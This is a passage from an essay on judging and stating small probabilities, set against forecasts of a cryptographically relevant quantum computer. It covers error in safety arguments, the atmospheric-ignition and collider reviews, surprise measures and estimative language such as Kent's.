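The scientist's calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability that the event happens if the argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the event has a 1% chance of happening if it is. The case where the argument is sound then adds about 0.000000001 to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. The total is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

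A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. A study of biomedical journals that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, using a theory of heat that left out radioactivity, which was still undiscovered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model ignored the reactions of one kind of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation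 error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An argument is sound only if all three parts hold, so its reliability is P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation).

For a forecast like Gidney's, this correction is small and can go either way. If his reasoning had a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the chance of a CRQC in that case were 50%, his 10% forecast would become 14%. If the chance in that case were zero, it would become 9%. A forecast near zero, however, has almost no room to fall, so allowing for error can move it noticeably only upward.

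The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to measure. Finding a mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge likely to collapse. A forecaster who discards a flawed argument goes back to the probability they would have given without it, which for some events was already extremely low. Ord and colleagues use this reasoning to answer the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out.

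They also apply the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should accept a calculated probability of one in a billion at face value. If their method gives one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure. This reply is persuasive as long as the one in a million is reasonable, which again depends on P(X|not A).

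### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 a small group of physicists in Berkeley discussed whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Edward Teller had suggested that the heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) contains the full interview.

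A later and more careful version survives as report LA-602 from Los Alamos National Laboratory, written in 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. The report compares the energy that nitrogen reactions would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at such temperatures, so the report deliberately exaggerates the danger wherever there was uncertainty. It assumes, for instance, that the nuclei react about as readily as their size allows.

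Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The one finding the paper called disquieting was that the margin shrank to a small factor at the highest temperatures. The paper added that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures, and that another effect, in which light carries energy away from the electrons, would then help to quench the reaction.

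The report gives no probability. It concludes that expecting the reaction to spread is unreasonable, but it leaves a "distant" chance that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. It also calls further work highly desirable, because the argument is complex and has little experimental support. In terms of the formula, the argument makes P(X|A) practically zero, and the caveats about its complexity and lack of experimental support concern P(not A).

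The argument is stronger than a single calculation because it has two parts. Burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, and a bomb couldn't heat enough air in the first place. Bethe later stressed a version of the second part, explaining that a bomb contains so much inert material that its surroundings stay far cooler than its core. Both parts would have to be wrong for the atmosphere to ignite. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be one in a million, and even then ignition would not be certain.

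The number people usually attach to this story, "three in a million", is doubtful. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if calculations put the chance below three in a million. That makes the number a limit on the risk he would accept, not a calculated result. Horgan describes it as odds that Compton had calculated, and gives them as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that Compton never saw his calculations.

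So nobody should cite three in a million as the physicists' estimate, though the possibility of error alone could produce a risk of roughly that size. If the chance of a flaw was one in a thousand, and the chance of ignition given a flaw was a few in a thousand, the risk would be a few in a million.

Bethe's language changed over the years. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In his rebuttal in the 1970s he called it "simply impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. He had good reason to be more confident by then, after hundreds of atmospheric tests. But he told Horgan that he had already been completely certain at the first test in July 1945. He was right about the atmosphere, but it is less clear that anyone was entitled to complete certainty, since Castle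 Bravo later showed that Los Alamos could make a serious mistake about which nuclear reactions mattered. However, the Castle Bravo team was trying to predict the most likely yield, while LA-602 deliberately assumed the worst.

### The collider reviews

A similar question arose half a century later, when some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One analysis, which became an important part of RHIC's safety case, used this evidence to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

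Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk of two in a billion. Readers can therefore learn very little about the actual risk from the stated figure. The 0.3% isn't an estimate of that risk either, because many errors would have been harmless.

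In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so even if such disasters were common, the few remaining observers would see an undamaged world. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the date at which the Earth formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. This strengthened the original conclusion, but RHIC had by then been running for five years with a flawed safety argument.

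When the Large Hadron Collider was about to open, the main worry was that it might create black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with several arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then similar black holes created by cosmic rays would already have become stuck in the Earth, evidently without harming it. If they were stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

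Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the matter. For illustration, they assumed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. Since a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, its probability would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. A physicist could reply that a flaw in the argument about dense stars, for example, leaves the evaporation argument untouched, so a flaw that undermines the whole safety case is much less likely than a flaw in one part of it. The disagreement is about how independent the arguments are.

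Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave one of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. That figure may be reasonable as a statement about what follows from known physics, but not as a credence. A credence that low would require the chance of an important mistake, multiplied by the chance of disaster given that mistake, to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is that reliable. It would have been more accurate to say "far too small to calculate usefully, unless we have misunderstood the physics."

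### How people misjudge small chances

Even an expert with a good argument may struggle to turn it into a probability. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to give them too much weight. Some specialists round small probabilities to zero. One respondent in the 2024 quantum survey put the odds of breaking RSA within five years at "exactly zero", but added that progress might accelerate very suddenly.

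The way someone asks for a probability affects the answer. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a project that needed about a thousand probabilities from two cancer specialists. The researchers first asked the doctors to mark each probability on a line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The doctors found that the line gave them little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. Asking them to imagine a hundred patients failed for rare conditions, because they couldn't picture that many. Comparisons with lotteries took too long and often involved situations that were hard to imagine.

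The researchers then wrote out each question in words and put both numbers and phrases on the scale. The two oncologists were comfortable with this and gave 150 to 200 answers an hour. But one problem remained at the low end of the scale, where "improbable" appeared near 15%. Oncologists avoid the word "impossible" with patients and say "improbable" instead, so these two read it as 5% or less.

Percentages can inflate small estimates, because people who answer in whole numbers can't go below 1% without saying zero. Someone who thinks an event is very unlikely may write 1% or 2% when their reasons support one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert and public forecasts, asked people about the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who answered in the form "one in X", with examples of other rare events for comparison, gave a typical figure thousands of times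 lower than those who answered in percentages.

This suggests that many people have no stable number in mind. It doesn't prove that the lower answers were better, because examples of very rare events may pull estimates down, just as a percentage scale may pull them up. An interviewer can test for this by asking the question in both forms and comparing the answers with something familiar, such as coin tosses. The probability of three heads in a row is 12.5%, ten in a row about one in a thousand, and twenty in a row about one in a million. An expert who gives a CRQC a 1% chance but would be as surprised by it as by twenty heads in a row needs to reconsider one of those judgements.

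### Ranges, and the objection to any number

A range is more truthful than a single number when an expert has several models and no good way to choose between them. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the hardware needed to break the elliptic curve cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum at between 0.5 million and 320 million physical qubits. Giving only one figure from that range would hide the assumptions behind it.

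Probabilities are less simple, because someone who must place a single bet needs a single number. If an expert thinks two models are equally plausible, and one gives 2% while the other gives 18%, the expert's credence is 10%. It is useful to add the detail, as in "10%, but 2% or 18% depending on whether error correction scales", because listeners then know what evidence would change the forecast. "Between 2% and 18%" alone is worse, because it could describe two models, a disagreement among colleagues, or the edges of a survey band.

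One-sided estimates can be just as unclear. Bashiri, in *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, announced a report in which Germany's information security agency gave a "conservative" estimate that cryptographically relevant quantum computers (CRQCs) are likely within 16 years. An engineer might take "conservative" to mean that the agency assumed slow progress, so the machine could well come sooner, while a security officer might think the agency assumed fast progress, so 16 years is close to the worst case.

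Some critics reject numerical probabilities for unprecedented events. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes distinguished risks that people can calculate, as in roulette, from uncertainties they have no basis for calculating. On this view, "10%" for a CRQC is a feeling presented as a measurement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers with the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. It points out that those engineers had no large statistical trials either. Managers still had to decide whether to launch, and they had only rough expert judgements to rely on.

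Critics can reply that a made-up number is uninformative even when people have to make a choice, and that people can often choose without one, for example by picking plans that work tolerably well in every case. This is a good objection to an estimate like 10⁻⁴⁰, which nobody could check and which a small change in the assumptions would alter by many powers of ten. It is much weaker against an estimate like 10%, because evidence can narrow the range. The evidence on quantum hardware, for example, makes both 0.01% and 90% hard to defend as probabilities of a breakthrough by 2030.

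## Predicting an event and being surprised by its absence

Experts who distrust numerical probabilities often talk about surprise instead. Aaronson wrote in 2024 that a decade of real effort without hundreds of fault-tolerant qubits running millions of gates "would be a surprise". This is a much stronger claim than his later description of an early machine as a live possibility, because someone who would be surprised not to see a machine must think it very likely.

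The probability that a statement about surprise implies depends on how improbable an event has to be before it surprises the speaker. Suppose someone is surprised by events they gave less than a 10% chance, and not by others. Four common statements then imply the following probabilities.

| Statement | Probability of X |
|---|---|
| "I predict X" | More than 50% |
| "I would be surprised if X happened" | Less than 10% |
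| "I would not be surprised if X happened" | 10% or more |
| "I would be surprised if X did not happen" | More than 90% |

Anyone who would be surprised by the absence of X also predicts X, because surprise requires giving X a probability above 90%, while prediction requires only a probability above 50%. But an expert can predict X without being surprised by its absence. For example, an expert who gives X a 60% chance predicts it, but also gives its absence a 40% chance, which is too high for surprise. A different threshold for surprise changes the numbers but not this relationship. Someone who is surprised only by events they gave less than a 2% chance must be more than 98% sure of X to be surprised by its absence.

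"I would not be surprised" is the weakest of the four statements, since someone can truthfully say it of an event they think is 10% likely or 99% likely. Listeners often take it as a mild prediction, perhaps because people seldom say it about things they think are nearly certain. Gidney, who puts the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) by 2030 at about 10%, could say that one wouldn't surprise him and still bet against it.

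The table marks surprise as either present or absent, but people can be slightly surprised. In *The surprise account of modal knowledge acquisition*, Boardman (2026) describes surprise as a reaction to a violated expectation. Expecting something, in this sense, requires a credence above 0.5 but less commitment than outright belief. By this definition, the expert who gives X a 60% chance should be slightly surprised if X doesn't happen. Boardman distinguishes this from the significant surprise people normally feel when something contradicts an outright belief. The table is about surprise strong enough for an expert to mention.

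### Fifty unlikely breakthroughs

A physicist can consistently say that she doesn't predict any particular breakthrough next year but would be surprised if there were none, because these are different events. Suppose she has fifty possible breakthroughs in mind and gives each a 5% chance, so that she expects 2.5 of them on average. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. She would therefore be surprised by any particular breakthrough and by the absence of all fifty.

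The 8% depends heavily on the breakthroughs being independent. Suppose instead that research funding has an even chance of collapsing. If it collapses, no breakthrough happens, and if it doesn't, each breakthrough has a 10% chance. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of none is now slightly above 50%, so a year without one should not surprise her.

The case of the fifty breakthroughs resembles a well-known puzzle about belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that philosophers distinguish full belief, where a person simply takes something to be true, from degrees of belief, or credences. A natural way to connect the two is to say that people believe whatever they give a credence above some threshold, such as 99%. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so by this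 rule a person should believe of every ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows to be false.

The lottery paradox is a conflict between the threshold rule and two traditional requirements for rational belief. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, states these requirements as consistency and deductive closure. Deductive closure means that a person who believes some claims also believes whatever follows from them. Raising the threshold doesn't remove the conflict, because a large enough lottery recreates it.

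Henry Kyburg, the philosopher who devised the lottery paradox, gave up deductive closure. A person could then believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will. Boardman's distinction suggests instead that people may expect their ticket to lose but shouldn't believe it outright. Kern-Isberner and colleagues keep both requirements and reject the idea that belief is just high credence.

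Forecasters can avoid the problem by stating probabilities instead of rounding them to "will" or "won't". Rounding is misleading when a report contains many predictions. If an expert makes a hundred independent predictions, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 0.6%. Someone who reads the predictions as facts will be surprised by errors that the expert expected.

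### Surprise in bits

One measure of surprise is surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* bits for an outcome with probability *p*. An outcome that was certain has a surprisal of zero, a fair coin landing heads has one bit, and three heads in a row have three bits. For an expert who gives a CRQC a 10% chance, its arrival has a surprisal of 3.3 bits and its absence only 0.15.

Surprisals of independent events add up, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Two independent 10% events have a combined probability of 1% and a combined surprisal of 6.6 bits.

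Surprisal is also useful for comparing theories or forecasters. Arbital's *Shift towards the hypothesis of least surprise*, an introduction to Bayes' rule, compares hypotheses by how much probability each assigned to the evidence. Suppose one expert gave a CRQC a 10% chance and another gave it 1%. If the machine arrives, its surprisal is 3.3 bits for the first expert and 6.6 for the second. This 3.3-bit difference means the arrival favours the first expert's view by a factor of ten. If no machine arrives, that favours the second expert's view, but only by a factor of 1.1. The logarithmic scoring rule uses the same formula to grade forecasts.

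Surprisal often fails to describe what people find surprising, though. In a lottery that draws six numbers from 49, every draw has a probability of about one in 14 million and a surprisal of nearly 24 bits. A draw of 4, 11, 19, 23, 38 and 45 would surprise nobody, while 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 would probably lead to an investigation. Maguire, Moser and colleagues argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that surprising observations, besides being improbable, suggest that the observer's model is wrong and that something else caused the result.

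A defender of surprisal can reply that comparing hypotheses shows this. A rigged machine is much more likely than a fair one to produce the numbers 1 to 6, but no more likely to produce the jumbled draw. This is a good reply, but it works only if someone has thought of the rigged machine. The probability of a draw in a fair lottery doesn't show whether that draw should cause suspicion.

Surprisal also can't be zero for both an event and its absence. At 50% probability, each has a surprisal of one bit, and lowering one raises the other. An expert who says "it would not shock me, but I do not predict it" may want to report no surprise either way.

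### Potential surprise

In 1949, the British economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a measure that allows this, called potential surprise. He was interested in decisions that a person can't repeat under the same conditions, such as starting a business. The decision-maker imagines an outcome and asks how surprised they would be if it happened while they still saw the world as they do now. Potential surprise is zero if nothing seems to stand in the way of the outcome. It reaches a maximum, say 10, if the person rejects the outcome completely.

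*Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) reproduces the rules from Shackle's 1961 book almost word for word. At least one of an event and its opposite must have zero potential surprise, because a person can't disbelieve both, and both can have zero. "A or B" has the lower of the two values, since either would make it true. An outcome that requires several steps is only as surprising as its most surprising step.

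In this system, a person believes that X will happen if they would be at all surprised if it didn't. An expert who assigns a potential surprise of 4 to a CRQC arriving by 2030, and zero to it not arriving, believes that it won't arrive. An expert who assigns zero to both has no belief either way.

Another reason Shackle avoided probabilities was that people can't list everything that might happen. Derbyshire illustrates this with someone who draws a yellow ball from an urn she thought contained only red and black ones. If she had divided all her probability between red and black, Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of yellow above zero, so she has to start again. She could have reserved some probability for "another colour", but it isn't clear how much, and people tend to reserve too little. For example, a person may give a lower probability to being delayed tomorrow than the total they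 would give to oversleeping, traffic and other separate causes.

Potential surprises don't have to add up to a fixed total, so Shackle could give "something I haven't thought of" zero potential surprise without changing any other value. This is attractive for encryption, where a list of threats may leave out the one that succeeds. But "something I haven't thought of" then has the same value as every other outcome rated zero, and nobody can tell from the number whether it deserves 1% of the defence budget or half of it.

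There is some evidence that asking people what would surprise them widens the range of outcomes they imagine. Derbyshire and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a scenario-planning method. Participants gave more extreme values when asked for surprising ones than when asked for ones that were "extreme, yet still probable". Derbyshire says that the trial did not directly test Shackle's theory. It also did not show which answers were more realistic, since the question about surprise may simply have encouraged people to exaggerate.

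Shackle's rule for several steps is hard to accept. If a breakthrough requires six independent steps, each with a potential surprise of 3, the rule gives the whole sequence a 3. Most people would find six mildly surprising successes in a row much more surprising than one. The numbers are also personal and not tied to bets or frequencies, so nobody can check whether one expert's 3 means the same as another's.

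The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that Shackle exaggerated the conflict between potential surprise and probability. In *Dissonance and Consistency according to Shackle and Shafer* (1981), he argues that potential surprise measures disbelief, which has its own use in inquiry alongside probability. He also calls Shackle's method for revising the numbers after new evidence "a shambles", even in its corrected form. This is a serious defect for forecasting, because forecasters have to revise as news arrives.

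### Ranking functions

Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher, solved the revision problem in the 1980s with ranking functions. A ranking function κ gives every claim a rank of zero, a positive whole number or infinity. The rank measures how strongly a person disbelieves the claim, and zero means they do not disbelieve it. The person believes A if its opposite has a rank above zero, and suspends judgement if A and its opposite both have rank zero.

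Kern-Isberner and colleagues give the rules as follows. A contradiction has infinite rank, and a claim that must be true has rank zero. For any A and B,

κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}

κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B given A).

The first formula matches Shackle's. The second is new, and it lets a person work out what to believe after learning something. Suppose an expert assigns rank 0 to good enough qubits by 2030, rank 1 to having enough of them if they are good enough, and rank 1 to enough speed if both conditions are met. A CRQC then has rank 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the expert disbelieves fairly firmly that one will arrive. If the expert learns that a machine with enough good qubits exists, the rank of a CRQC falls to 1. The expert still disbelieves that one will arrive, but less firmly.

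Ranks can also represent uncertain news and changes of mind. In an example by Kern-Isberner and colleagues, someone who knows nothing about Tweetie hears that Tweetie is a bird and comes to believe that it can fly. The person then hears, from a less convincing source, that Tweetie is a penguin. A small shift in the ranks is enough for the person to believe that Tweetie is a penguin and can't fly.

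The three measures differ most in how they combine events.

| | Surprisal | Potential surprise | Ranking function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, if both cannot happen | Add the probabilities, then convert to bits | Take the lower value | Take the lower rank |
| A and then B | Add the surprisal of A to that of B given A | Take the higher value | Add the rank of A to that of B given A |
| An event and its opposite both at zero | Impossible | Allowed | Allowed |

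Ranking functions avoid the lottery paradox. If every ticket's winning had a rank above zero, then "some ticket wins" would also have a rank above zero, and the person would disbelieve something they know to be true. So at least one ticket's winning must have rank zero, and since the lottery is fair, every ticket's must. The person therefore suspends judgement about each ticket. Beliefs stay consistent and closed even under a stricter standard, such as counting a claim as believed only if its negation ranks above 5.

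The same rule causes a problem with the fifty breakthroughs. The physicist wants to disbelieve in each one and yet be surprised if none happens. If each has a rank above zero, so does "at least one happens", and she must believe that none will, even though the chance of at least one was 92%. To be surprised if none happens, she has to give rank zero to some particular breakthrough that she thinks has a 5% chance. Shackle's rules have the same consequence. She expects at least one breakthrough only because there are so many chances, and taking the lowest value ignores how many there are.

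Treating ranks as rough probabilities, with each step up making an event perhaps ten times less likely, is a doubtful way to repair this. The formulas look similar, with ranks added where probabilities are multiplied, but Kern-Isberner and colleagues warn against reading ranks as probabilities, because belief would again become high probability and the lottery paradox would return. The size of one rank is also chosen, like a unit of length, so a listener can't work out from an expert's "2" what odds to accept.

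Potential surprise and ranks describe what a person believes or leaves open, but they can't replace the 10% in Gidney's forecast. An expert who assigns zero to both the breakthrough and its absence might have a credence of 10%, 50% or 90% in the breakthrough, and a bank deciding how much to spend on new encryption needs to know which.

### What people find surprising

Psychologists have tested whether surprise simply follows from low probability, and sometimes it does. In 2000 Rainer Reisenzein asked people quiz questions, asked how confident they were in their answers, and then told them the correct answers. Their surprise corresponded closely to their earlier confidence.

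In *Making Sense of Surprise*, Maguire, Maguire and Keane describe a different pattern that Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren found in 2003. Participants read about Erik, a runner in a 5,000-metre race with two laps left. In one version, all the runners were close together. In the other, Erik was second and everyone except the leader was far behind him.

| | Runners close together | Erik second behind one leader |
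|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of Erik's chance of winning | 14.1% | 37.4% |
| Average surprise if he won, on a five-point scale | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Participants thought Erik's victory was much more likely in the second version, yet rated it slightly more surprising. If surprise depended only on probability, they should have found it much less surprising. Teigen and Keren concluded that surprise depends on the contrast between what happens and what people expected instead. People expect a clear leader to win, but no other result stands out when the runners are close together.

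If ten companies each have a 10% chance of being first to build a machine, no company is more likely to win than any other. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) by 2030 may also have a 10% chance, but the alternative, no CRQC by then, has a 90% chance. If people are surprised when an event contrasts with a more likely alternative, a CRQC should surprise them more than the winning company does, although the two probabilities are equal.

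Another explanation, from Maguire and colleagues, is that people are surprised by events they have trouble fitting into what they already understand. They asked 84 students about the chance of rain the next day. In one description it rained one day a week, and in another an area of high pressure was bringing clear, sunny weather. Students put the chance of rain at 15% in the first case and 16% in the second, but rated how surprising rain would be at 2.6 out of 7 in the first and 5.2 in the second. On this account, rain was more surprising in the second case because it is harder to explain during a sunny spell than in a place where it rains once a week.

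The researchers dropped 23 students who had given too high a chance of rain for the one-day-a-week description. This probably helped make the two probabilities so similar, but it is unlikely to explain a surprise rating twice as high. The result also fits the contrast theory, as Maguire and colleagues acknowledge, because the sunny forecast creates a clear expectation.

They therefore looked for cases where the theories disagree. Imagine answering the phone, expecting a colleague, and hearing an old friend. If you immediately remember asking the friend to call, you aren't surprised, even though you expected someone else. In further experiments, participants found unexpected outcomes less surprising when the story included something that made them possible. The size of the contrast did not correlate with surprise. Psychologists still disagree about how much the difficulty of explaining an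 event contributes to surprise.

On either theory, whether an expert says "I would be surprised" depends on more than probability. A specialist in error correction can easily explain how a CRQC might arrive early, so they might say "I wouldn't be surprised" at a credence of 3%. An outsider with the same credence but no such explanation might be astonished by an early arrival. A listener who wants to know the probability therefore still needs to ask for it.

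### What "might" asserts

"It might happen" is an even weaker claim than "it would not be surprising if it happened". On the standard account that Boardman uses, a detective who says "John might have done it" means that John's guilt is compatible with what the detective believes. The detective could put the probability at 80% or at one in a million. By this standard, nearly everyone can truthfully say "a CRQC might exist by 2030", including people who think it extremely unlikely. Gidney used "possible" in a much stricter sense, for chances above 10%.

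Boardman thinks that people often judge an event impossible if imagining it surprises them significantly. This suggests how an expert can go from "that would astonish me" to "that can't happen". Boardman points out that this method fails when the person's own beliefs are wrong or when the question is about what's possible given someone else's information. For example, John knows he is innocent, so he would get the wrong answer if he used this method to decide whether, given what the detective knows, he might be guilty.

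Whether something counts as possible may depend on more than what people already know. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking imagined a salvage crew looking for a sunken ship. The mate misreads an old log and says the wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a careful reading of the log would have shown that the ship sank many miles away. Hacking thought the mate was wrong to call the bay a possible location, because a practicable investigation would have ruled it out.

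Keith DeRose later argued that whether something counts as possible depends on what the relevant group knows and on the ways its members could find out more. If doctors have the result of a test that can rule out cancer, a relative who hasn't seen it may say, "I don't know whether it's possible that he has cancer. Only the doctors know." Similarly, if someone in a closed laboratory already knows that an encryption scheme is broken, an outside cryptographer who says "it might be secure" is right only relative to the public evidence. "Nothing published rules it out" would be clearer.

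Levi used the term "serious possibility" for anything consistent with what a person currently takes for granted. Something either is a serious possibility or isn't, and probability measures how likely each serious possibility is. "Live possibility" sounds similar, but in ordinary speech it also suggests that the event deserves attention now. An expert may think so because the event is likely or because it would be very harmful, and a reader can't tell which from the phrase alone.

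### What a missed date teaches

When a date passes without the breakthrough, how much should an expert's view change? Suppose an expert gives a route to a CRQC a 50% chance of working at all, and a 20% chance of succeeding by a certain date if it works. The chance of success by that date is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If the date passes without success, the new credence that the route works is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 44%.

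The credence falls only from 50% to 44%, because failure by that date was likely even if the route works. If a working route had a 90% chance of succeeding by then, the same failure would cut the credence to about 9%. The absence of an event is strong evidence against a theory only if the theory made the event likely.

But small updates accumulate. The table extends the example to more periods of the same length, each with a 20% chance of success if the route works.

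| Periods without success | Credence that the route works | Chance of success in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 9% |
| 5 | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |

An expert who still gives a 10% chance after ten failures needs a reason, such as visible progress toward the goal. Better hardware could easily be another. If it raises the chance of success for a working route to 60% in the second period, the overall chance in that period is 0.44 × 0.6, or about 27%. The expert would then be more confident of a breakthrough soon than before, despite being less sure that the route works.

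Aaronson's 2024 remark is an example of a forecast whose failure would surprise the forecaster. He based it on the fidelity of two-qubit gates. A fidelity of around 50% would have been impressive when he entered the field in the late 1990s, and by 2024 the best figures he had heard were about 99.9%. Known methods of error correction should start to become practical at around 99.99%. Measured by the logarithm of the error rate, engineers had covered about three-quarters of the distance from 50% to 99.99%, so he thought that "something unexpected would have to go wrong" to stop them. They would still have to maintain that fidelity while adding millions of qubits.

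If Aaronson is surprised only by outcomes he gave less than a 10% chance, his remark implies a chance above 90%, but only "if we really wanted that". He mentioned that AI could reduce demand by making quantum simulations of chemistry and materials increasingly unnecessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effort has an 80% chance of continuing, and that the machine has a 92% chance of arriving by 2034 if the effort continues and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is then about 78%. Someone with these credences would predict the machine and would not be surprised by its absence unless it followed a decade of serious effort.

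If 2034 comes without the machine and the expert has no other news, the chance that the effort faded rises from 20% to 71%. If the effort clearly continued, the machine's absence had only an 8% chance, and the expert has to look for another explanation. An undiscovered physical obstacle of the kind Kalai expects would certainly have stopped the machine. If such an obstacle accounted for 5 of those 8 percentage points and ordinary delays for the other 3, the expert's credence in the obstacle would rise from 5% to about 63%.

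## Choosing the words and numbers

An expert who has estimated a probability well can still fail to convey it by choosing the wrong word. In early 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split, Leo Szilard suspected that the splitting would release enough neutrons for the chain reaction he had conceived in 1933. Such a reaction could make bombs possible, so he wanted physicists to keep the idea secret. He asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to raise it with Enrico Fermi, who had also been thinking about a chain reaction.

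Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled about twenty years later that Fermi had responded "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction. When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of neutrons and a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it, and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

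Rabi objected to the word "remote", not to the figure of ten per cent. "Remote" can mean that something is improbable or that nobody needs to worry about it, and ten per cent supports only the first meaning. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing down the possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

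It also isn't clear whether Fermi's ten per cent referred to the neutrons alone or to a working chain reaction. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon that March. This doesn't show that ten per cent was a bad estimate, but nobody would have known Fermi's estimate if Rabi hadn't asked.

### Kent and "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a historian on the board that had approved the text, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was shaken, because he and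 his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 in favor of an attack and the highest was 80 to 20, so they had agreed on a sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was likely.

Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a table of odds. They first chose eleven phrases and gave each a number, but found their evidence too rough for such fine distinctions. They tried again with five grades, this time starting with the numbers. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5.

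They also made it a rule that analysts should save "possible" for important events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they cannot estimate, and should never add an adjective to it. This rules out "serious possibility", where "serious" hints at odds the writer hasn't stated.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that fixed meanings gave language a false precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, so a writer may choose a word carefully and still not get the meaning across.

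A survey by Kent's colleague David Wark supports both sides. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to give a percentage for each phrase on a list.

| Phrase | Most frequent answer (analysts / policy officers) | Share within 10 points of it (analysts / policy officers) |
|---|---|---|
| Some slight chance | 10% / 10% | 77% / 79% |
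| Unlikely | 20% / 20% | 80% / 79% |
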